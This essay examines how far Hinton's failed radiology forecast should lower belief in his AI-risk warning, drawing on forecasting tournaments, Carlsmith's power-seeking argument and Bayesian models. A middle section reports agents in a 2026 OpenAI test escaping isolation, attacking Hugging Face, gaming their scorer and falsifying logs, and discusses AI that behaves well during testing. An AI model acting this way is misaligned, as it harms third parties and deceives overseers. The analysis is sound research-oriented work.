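Both groups underestimated AI progress, as most forecasters have in recent years, but the experts gave higher probabilities to what happened. On any single result, their probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about 65, but this treats the results as independent. All four came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence in the experts' favor is closer to the ratio for a single result than to 65.

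The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. Those expectations were more accurate than the superforecasters' for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and AI happened to advance quickly.

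Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. So a group's median is a much better guide than one person's number, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Hinton's 10% or Huang's zero.

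### Were the accurate forecasters less worried?

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not differ consistently from the least accurate quarter in their views about risk.

A correlation near zero can mean that two things are unrelated or that the test was too weak to detect a relationship. With 169 people, chance alone will usually produce a correlation between −0.15 and 0.15, so a strong relationship between scores and worry would have been visible. But a score on 38 questions is a rough measure of skill. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is hard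 to tell from chance. Most of the questions weren't about AI, so the scores are an even rougher measure of skill at forecasting AI.

The range of skill was also narrow, because the institute had chosen people who were likely to be good. A study of professional basketball players might likewise find that height makes little difference.

The sceptics didn't score higher overall, even though the questions, if anything, should have favoured them. Someone who generally expects things to stay as they are would have scored well on all the unlikely events that didn't happen, and would also tend to doubt that AI will kill everyone. The sceptics may have lost on the AI questions the advantage they gained on the others.

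Some weak evidence from other contests suggests that accurate forecasters can be more worried about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement looked at forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for doing well in his 2023 contest, including Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, and noticed that several gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admits that the sample is tiny and that a worried person would tend to notice this kind of pattern.

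In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that people who believed strongly in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and his co-authors suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they won't be embarrassed by the result. This is plausible, but sceptics needn't fear embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 either. The same pattern would also appear if AI were fairly safe until it became much more capable than people, because both sides would then have good reason to agree about the near future.

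More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The experts will have been much closer on timing if he does, and only slightly further off if he doesn't, since they also thought it unlikely. Other questions cover the share of people working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy made up of software and information services. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over eight.

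If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, we will learn even less about whose forecasts to trust than we would learn about Hinton's 10% from a safe decade. Someone who had thought the experts' 0.35% and the superforecasters' 0.01% equally likely to be right should still give the experts' figure a 49.9% chance.

### Could any question settle the dispute?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics and asked them to look for cruxes, questions that would usually be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts from the 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed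 generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Several of the worried participants also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the sceptics were not the only good forecasters.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the other's view. With the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made quick forecasts on the best 33. By the end, each side could explain the other's arguments well, but they were barely closer to agreement. The sceptics' median estimate had gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments had begun to respond to AI after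 GPT-4 came out, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

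The effect is small partly for mathematical reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of some crux event at 20%. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The average of the two, weighted by probability, must equal 1% (0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41), because people who expect to be more worried later should be more worried now. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%, though a surprise could still change it a lot.

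The two sides agreed about much of what people argue over in public. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. Settling questions about near-term economic effects and many AI capabilities would do little to narrow their disagreement about risk. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A good record of predicting test scores is relevant to the first question but hardly to the others.

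These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants thought about the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a demonstration of roughly this kind, although it is probably easier for an AI to escape from a test than to survive for long while people are trying to shut it down.

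The dispute was also partly about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of them and the worried participants gave 40%. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

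Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This is sensible if the peers are responding to new evidence, but it makes the estimates within each group less independent.

We don't always need to decide which group is right. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI the largest share when they had to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different dangers. Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these risks yet.

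*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* estimates that a year of scientific progress would do as much harm as good if dangerous new biotechnology raised everyone's risk of death by about 0.12% a year. The tournament's forecasts imply an increase of between 0.002% and 0.04%, depending on the group of forecasters, so on this model science is worth the risk whichever group is right. Spending a little more on AI safety research might also be justified under either group's forecast. A proposal to stop developing AI altogether would be much harder to judge without choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

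### How far ahead can anyone forecast?

Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions. In one large comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. In 2022, the end of the century was more than a hundred times as far away. AI experts' long-run accuracy is also unproven, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, too few outcomes are known yet to check the calibration of anyone who forecasts AGI.

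The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on both of the institute's studies, first became known for showing how badly experts forecast. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he scored tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts by 284 specialists. As a group, they did only slightly better than chance and, like the individuals in the 2022 tournament, worse than simple extrapolation. Specialists who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and did especially poorly on long-range forecasts in their own field. That description fits both a scientist who is certain of doom because of a single theory and an executive who is certain that new technology always works out.

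Tetlock and several colleagues published a more encouraging study in 2023. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, on matters that change slowly. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some types of question even at 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders, so whether expertise helps at long range depends on the subject. By 1988 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, which gave the specialists some cases to learn from, whereas AI experts have none.

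Old predictions by futurists cover longer periods, but people who score them reach very different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In a 2022 essay he concluded that their record was mixed but fine, and no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasting. Later that year the software engineer Dan Luu scored a different set of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that most had been wrong far more often than right. Luu also thought the scoring Karnofsky relied on was too generous.

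One of Asimov's predictions shows how much scoring matters. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would see as well as hear the person they telephoned, and would even be able to call colonies on the moon. Video calls are now ordinary, but nobody lives on the moon. A generous scorer might count this as a hit because Asimov got the main idea right, while a strict one might count it as a miss or split it in two and give him half. If many of a futurist's predictions are like this, the same record can look good or terrible. Karnofsky and Luu also chose different people, and neither chose a random sample of those who have made long-range predictions.

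Luu also looked at how the futurists made their predictions. The few with good records tended to know their subject in detail and learn from their mistakes. The others often stretched one trend or favourite idea to cover everything, and Hinton made the same error in his forecast about radiologists' jobs.

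## Does the case for catastrophe repeat the radiology mistake?

People's scores on past forecasts are little help in deciding whose long-run estimates to trust. Critics can make better use of Hinton's mistake by asking why he got radiology wrong and checking whether the warning about AI depends on the same reasoning. If a bridge falls down because its engineer used a faulty formula for wind, the engineer's tunnels may still be sound, but nobody should cross the other bridges until the calculations have been redone.

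Where it applies, this shared-error test makes the argument from failed predictions much stronger. If the faulty step also appears in the warning, the warning loses the support that step gave it, even if the person giving it has been right about everything else.

### The errors of 2016

Hinton's forecast failed for reasons that could spoil almost any prediction about technology:

- He inferred the fate of a whole job from one task, reading scans.
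- He ignored how institutions and demand would respond.
- He judged a profession from outside it.
- He called an uncertain outcome obvious.

Gans has often seen scientists extrapolate from what they know to "calls for action that they don't fully understand", and he thinks the debate about AI is full of this.

Hinton has corrected some of these errors but not all. In his June 2026 interview with Big Technology, he said that demand for call centres, unlike demand for scans, is not very elastic, and that AI would replace everyone who works in them. The interviewer said that, according to people who build AI for customer service, it handles simple requests, such as resetting a password, and staff now spend longer on difficult calls. Neither man gave figures. Hinton now takes demand into account, but he again described a job as one routine task and predicted its end with complete confidence.

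### The warning as a series of premises

The test needs a version of the warning that sets out each step. The best known is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy and updated in 2022. It concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, that understand what they would gain from having power over people, and that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

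1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
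6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of all six. In 2021 he put it at about 5%, which he called "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Raising the probability of each premise from 60% to 70% would be enough to produce a change of that size, from 4.7% (0.6 to the sixth power) to 11.8%.

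Hinton's argument about subgoals is an argument for premises 3 and 4, since power is useful for reaching almost any goal. The table shows where the errors of 2016 could also affect Carlsmith's premises.

| Premises | Inferring a job from one task | Ignoring institutions and demand | Judging from outside the field | Calling it obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: people build and deploy very capable systems | Transfers if the evidence is test scores | Transfers to deployment, not to building | Transfers to deployment, not to building | Transfers to confident dates |
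| 3 and 4: some systems seek power in unintended ways | Transfers partly: behaviour in a test may not carry over | Transfers partly: customers may reject unreliable systems | Transfers little when AI scientists are judging | Transfers to anyone who is sure either way |
| 5: people fail to stop them | Transfers: skill at hacking is not skill at running a country | Transfers most strongly here | Transfers: the outcome depends on governments, companies and armies | Transfers to near-certainty of doom, not to a 10% estimate |
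| 6: the loss is a catastrophe | Does not transfer | Does not transfer | Transfers partly: this is a question of ethics | Transfers little: most people would agree |

The errors apply mainly to premises 2 and 5, which are about what people will do. They apply only partly to premises 3 and 4, which depend more on how AI systems learn and what they learn to pursue, and hardly at all to premise 6. The radiology story is therefore a good reason to doubt that people would be helpless against AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended. Doubt about premise 5 alone still matters, because halving its probability also halves the total probability.

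Considering institutions and demand can also make the risk look larger. Demand for scans kept radiologists in work, but companies facing demand for AI have a reason to deploy systems before they understand them, which makes premise 2 more likely to be true.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a theory that would explain the radiology story well and also challenges premise 5. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

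Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. A new method can improve test scores quickly. Turning it into a reliable product takes longer, because developers have to find out how it fails in use. People and organisations then need time to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

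One of their examples is a tool that the company Epic developed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case about safety depends on distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. Many people who fear AI assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. A company can give an AI system only the access it needs for its task, monitor it, have outsiders audit it, and install circuit breakers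 that stop it when it crosses a set limit. People wouldn't need to approve every action, a task they would soon do without really checking.

Carlsmith grants part of this. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so more intelligent machines would control the fate of humans. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Humans also design AI systems, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

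Hinton fears that an AI system could cause chaos just by talking to people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that participants in tests of AI persuasion usually have little at stake, such as when they say whether they believe a claim or give a £20 bonus to charity. That is a fair criticism of the tests, but it doesn't show what AI could achieve when the stakes are higher.

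Narayanan and Kapoor also think that adoption filters out dangerous systems. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control over something important. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research might settle the question. Asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

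Their theory has gaps, some of which they acknowledge. They leave out military AI, where governments may accept risks that a hospital wouldn't. They also admit that neither market forces nor regulators did enough about the harms people blame on social media, partly because it is hard to prove what caused those harms. Institutions respond to new technology, but sometimes slowly or badly.

### How have Narayanan and Kapoor changed their position?

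In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor admit they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think there is a good reason for it, because new AI features reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They still think people take years to change how they work.

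They also write that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The radiology example that people cite against Hinton is good evidence for the economic argument that better AI doesn't remove the barriers to using it. The safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Hospitals' experience with software that reads scans is very little evidence for that, because hospitals didn't have to stop the software from escaping their control.

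A comparison in the guide also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about social forecasts. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the rapid self-improvement scenario *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he mostly got its effects on society wrong, which he conceded. He is only one forecaster, but like Hinton, he predicted AI's abilities more accurately than people's responses to them.

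The most important change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think this would lead to superintelligence, because many limits on AI lie outside the technology. But they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan said that their framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement.

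In a later comment on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does, Narayanan wrote that they did not suggest superintelligence was close. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task, and he thinks this bottleneck keeps people in control. But he thinks people could lose control under "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement with no people involved. He considers full RSI a better target for regulation than the amount of computation a model uses. He and Hinton now agree on at least one way people could lose control, though they still disagree about how likely it is and how soon it could happen.

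### Would slow adoption prevent a catastrophe?

Hinton's radiology forecast had a deadline, whereas Carlsmith writes that his main arguments don't require dangerous systems to arrive by a particular date. He chose 2070 to remind readers that many of them would live to see whether he was right. If these systems arrive in 2090 instead, the reasoning in premises 3 to 5 will be just as good or bad as it is now, though the date affects how much we can learn about later systems from today's.

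Slow adoption can also delay a harm without removing its cause. If developers can't reliably control what their systems pursue, a company that waits until 2045 to use them will still have that problem, unless someone has solved it. Dan Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) separates claims about the direction AI is taking from claims about its speed and scale. Radiologists' continued employment is evidence mainly about speed. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

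The adoption filter may also fail against a system that behaves well in order to pass. Hospitals could find the faults in Epic's sepsis tool because it had no way of hiding them. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI system that sought power would work against people trying to stop it. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), this danger requires some systems to know whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this could behave well until people trusted it.

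Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception of this kind as an engineering problem. They say researchers can examine the inside of an AI system and use other AI systems to help catch it lying. They may be right, but that depends on whether detection improves as fast as deception. The history of electricity can't answer that question, because electric motors couldn't deliberately run better during inspections.

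Delay still helps a lot if people use the time well. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. People could learn from Cruise's failures because its cars were on the roads of a few cities, where regulators could see what went wrong and stop the cars. If AI spreads slowly through other important work, developers and regulators will probably find many faults while they are still small. That is a good reason to give premise 5 a lower probability.

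The barriers that slowed AI in radiology give the least protection inside AI laboratories, where any self-improvement would probably start. Rules and insurers don't stop a laboratory from running a new model on its own computers, so it can adopt its own systems almost immediately.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Employers' slowness to adopt AI does not protect against an AI system that acts without anyone adopting it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

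The trouble began mostly with agents that had received impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a way to trick the software that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in because it might help the group. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for others. Many also wanted to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained such changes, all of them small.

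The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check their method. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. No customer or employer had adopted it, so the adoption filter never applied. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. The incident is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. They could reply that giving thousands of agents a task and computers to work on is already a kind of deployment,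 and that OpenAI failed to use the controls they recommend. That reply would be reasonable, but it would mean that controls have to start inside the laboratory, long before adoption.

The attack gives some support to premises 3 and 4, because the agents sought access nobody meant them to have in order to reach their goal. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. But Scientific American describes the damage disclosed so far as limited, and it was far below the $1 trillion in premise 4. METR found no sign that the agents wanted to rule anyone. In the cases it examined, they falsified records to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

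The attack is much weaker evidence for premise 5. It weakened when many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. People regained control, although agents later broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. It is also easier to stop agents running on the computers of a company that wants them stopped than agents that have copied themselves elsewhere.

OpenAI limited the scope of METR's investigation, and the investigators spent only six days on site. They did not examine several of the most important questions: whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. They had to rely heavily on AI to analyse the records, which were too long for people to read in full.

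*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems are bound to produce occasionally. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that the test itself was "totally normal", but that the models had now become capable enough for a failed test to harm real systems. If he is right, the same ordinary mistakes will become more dangerous as models improve, unless precautions improve too.

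### What is Hinton an expert on?

Hinton's work on neural networks gives his opinion on premises 3 and 4 more weight than most people's, but someone can know how to build AI without having studied how it could go wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, and it is close to Hinton's own argument.

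Field found that the experts fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people could always turn off and those who expected it to develop drives of its own. The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research, which Field takes as a reason to explain its basic ideas better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and knowing a theory's terms doesn't show that it is true. More than three-quarters of the respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers among the respondents came from a single fellowship programme.

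Hinton has no comparable expertise in hospital labour markets, as he now admits, or in how governments, companies and armies would respond to an AI system that was getting out of control. Premise 5 depends heavily on that response, which is also partly outside the field of computer scientists such as Narayanan and Kapoor. Historians of regulation, security engineers and people who have managed large emergencies may be better judges of it.

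Hinton's 10% combines his judgements of both how likely AI systems are to seek power against their developers' wishes and how likely people are to fail to stop them if they do. Listeners would learn more if he gave a separate number for each. His expertise is a good reason to take the first number seriously, but the second is outside his field, as radiologists' jobs were.

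## How much should a failed prediction lower belief in a warning?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five signs that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree
- what other experts think of their competence, as shown by degrees and prizes
- whether they have interests or biases that could distort their views
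- how often they have been right before

Goldman thought the track record might be the most useful of the five. Laypeople can't check many expert claims at first but can easily check them later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't.

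Goldman uses track records mainly to show that someone is an expert, whereas Hinton's critics use his to show that he isn't one. A lack of expertise is harder to show from a single case. A doctor who picks the right drug out of thousands is unlikely to have guessed, but even an excellent doctor sometimes picks the wrong one. How much one miss should count depends on how often good forecasters miss compared with bad ones.

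### A worked example

*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a belief given new evidence, to arguments from people who may be unreliable. The theorem relies on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 should leave the belief unchanged, and the higher the ratio is above 1, the more the evidence supports the claim.

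A listener also needs some idea of how an unreliable speaker behaves. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a simple model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2003. In it, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin. The example below treats unreliable speakers the same way but allows reliable speakers to make mistakes.

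This example uses illustrative numbers and an imaginary speaker. A listener thinks there is a 70% chance that the speaker is reliable. Confident forecasts come true 90% of the time if the speaker is reliable and 50% of the time if not. A reliable speaker warns of a danger 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not. An unreliable speaker warns 50% of the time in either case. Before hearing any warning, the listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real (the prior).

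1. Suppose one of the speaker's confident forecasts fails. Reliable speakers miss 10% of the time and unreliable ones 50%, so the chance that this speaker is reliable falls from 0.7 to (0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.32.
2. Without the miss, the probability of a warning would be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 if the danger is real, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.71 ÷ 0.29, or 2.45. Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by 2.45 gives about 12.2 to 95, so the warning raises belief in the danger from 5% to 11.4%.
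3. With the miss, the same sums give 0.595 and 0.405. The likelihood ratio is now only 1.47, and the warning raises belief to 7.2%.
4. The forecast and the warning may be about different subjects. If only 30% of the loss of reliability carries over, the chance that the speaker is reliable about the danger falls to 0.59 instead of 0.32, and belief rises to 9.9%.

The failed prediction therefore removes about two-thirds of what the warning had added to the listener's belief, but the listener still thinks the danger more likely than before the warning. Even if the listener became certain that the speaker was unreliable, belief would only return to the prior of 5%.

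Listeners who redo the calculation reach the same figure whether they learn of the miss before or after the warning. Someone who hears the warning first and settles on 11.4% should lower that figure to 7.2% after learning of the miss. People can easily forget this step and only decide to trust the speaker less next time.

People seem to consider the source and the evidence together. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 school students to judge short arguments, including one that a drug was safe because studies had found no side effects. Students found the arguments more convincing when they cited fifty studies instead of one, and when they came from the journal *Science* instead of a circular email. The number of studies made more difference when the source was reliable, as Bayes' theorem predicts. The experiment did not test whether people reduce their trust by the right amount after a source makes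 a mistake.

### Could a warning ever be evidence of safety?

A warning can push belief below the prior only if the speaker warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model, the other one that Merdes and colleagues examine, allows for such sources, including consistent liars. Hinton's critics don't accuse him of this. At worst, they think he would warn of danger whatever the facts were, and such a warning gives a listener no evidence either way.

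A failed prediction does weaken a warning more when the speaker is habitually alarmed, though. If unreliable speakers in the example warned 95% of the time instead of 50%, the warning would raise belief to 9.5% before the miss and only 6.3% after it. If Byju is right that Hinton is habitually alarmed, Hinton's warning deserves less weight, but it still isn't a reason to feel safe.

Listeners who discount a warning rely mostly on their prior beliefs about the risk, and people disagree far more about those than about Hinton's credibility. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticises Tyler Cowen for arguing that we should go ahead with AI because nobody can foresee its effects. Alexander replies that nobody could predict what would happen if a huge alien spaceship were approaching the Earth, but that this uncertainty would hardly be reassuring.

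Past cases don't supply an obvious prior either. One could say that none of about a hundred major inventions since farming has killed everyone, so the risk is close to zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, so the risk is close to 100%. Both comparisons are shaky, because some of those predecessors may have evolved into their successors instead of being killed by them, and none of the inventions could make its own plans. Anyone who chooses either reference class therefore has to argue for it.

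The table repeats the worked example for three listeners with different priors.

| Belief before the warning | After the warning, no miss | After the warning, with a miss that carries over fully | With a miss of which 30% carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 38.0% | 26.9% | 34.2% |

A listener who starts out 20% confident in a warning and fully discounts the speaker still ends up far more worried than one who starts at 1% and doesn't discount the speaker. Two people who argue about whether Hinton's radiology forecast discredits him may instead disagree about how dangerous AI seemed to them before he spoke.

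### How much of the miss carries over?

The 30% in the example is a guess, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI. *Evaluating expertise*, an essay on choosing whom to defer to, describes three ways of judging an expert. The first is to look only at past accuracy. The second is to examine how the expert reasons, which can also show how far the expertise extends. The third is to rely on other experts' opinions of that person.

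A failed near-term forecast gives little reason to lower belief in a warning by much, because the 2022 tournament found no clear link between people's short-run scores and their long-run estimates of risk. In Hinton's case, the right reduction seems to depend on the reasoning behind each part of his warning. Belief should fall a lot where he repeats an error from 2016, such as judging how institutions will respond without having studied them, and only a little where he relies on what he knows about neural networks.

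A miss also counts for more if the speaker was very sure. The example assumes that a reliable speaker's confident forecasts fail 10% of the time. Hinton called the fate of radiologists "completely obvious", and a reliable speaker who is that sure might be wrong only 1% of the time. One such miss would lower the chance that the speaker is reliable from 0.7 to about 0.04, and the warning would then raise belief only to 5.3%. This is the strongest case critics can make from a single forecast. It assumes that the miss counts fully against the speaker's reliability about risk, and that Hinton was sure of the five-year date, although he also mentioned ten years.

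### Hits as well as misses

The example so far gives the speaker only one forecast, but most people who warn about AI have made many. A reliable speaker is 1.8 times as likely as an unreliable one to score a hit (0.9 ÷ 0.5) but only a fifth as likely to score a miss (0.1 ÷ 0.5), so a speaker needs about three hits to make up for one miss. The next table assumes that the record carries over fully and that the forecasts are independent of one another.

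| What the listener knows | Chance that the speaker is reliable | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No past forecasts | 0.70 | 11.4% |
| One miss | 0.32 | 7.2% |
| One miss and one hit | 0.46 | 8.5% |
| Nine hits and one miss | 0.99 | 17.1% |
| Five hits and five misses | 0.01 | 5.1% |
| A critic searched ten forecasts and found at least one miss | 0.60 | 10.1% |

The last row applies to most public arguments. Even a reliable speaker, whose forecasts are right 90% of the time, has a 65% chance of missing at least once in ten forecasts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so a critic who looks for a miss will usually find one. That miss is much weaker evidence against the speaker than a miss on a forecast the critic picked in advance. To make a stronger case, the critic has to count the correct forecasts too.

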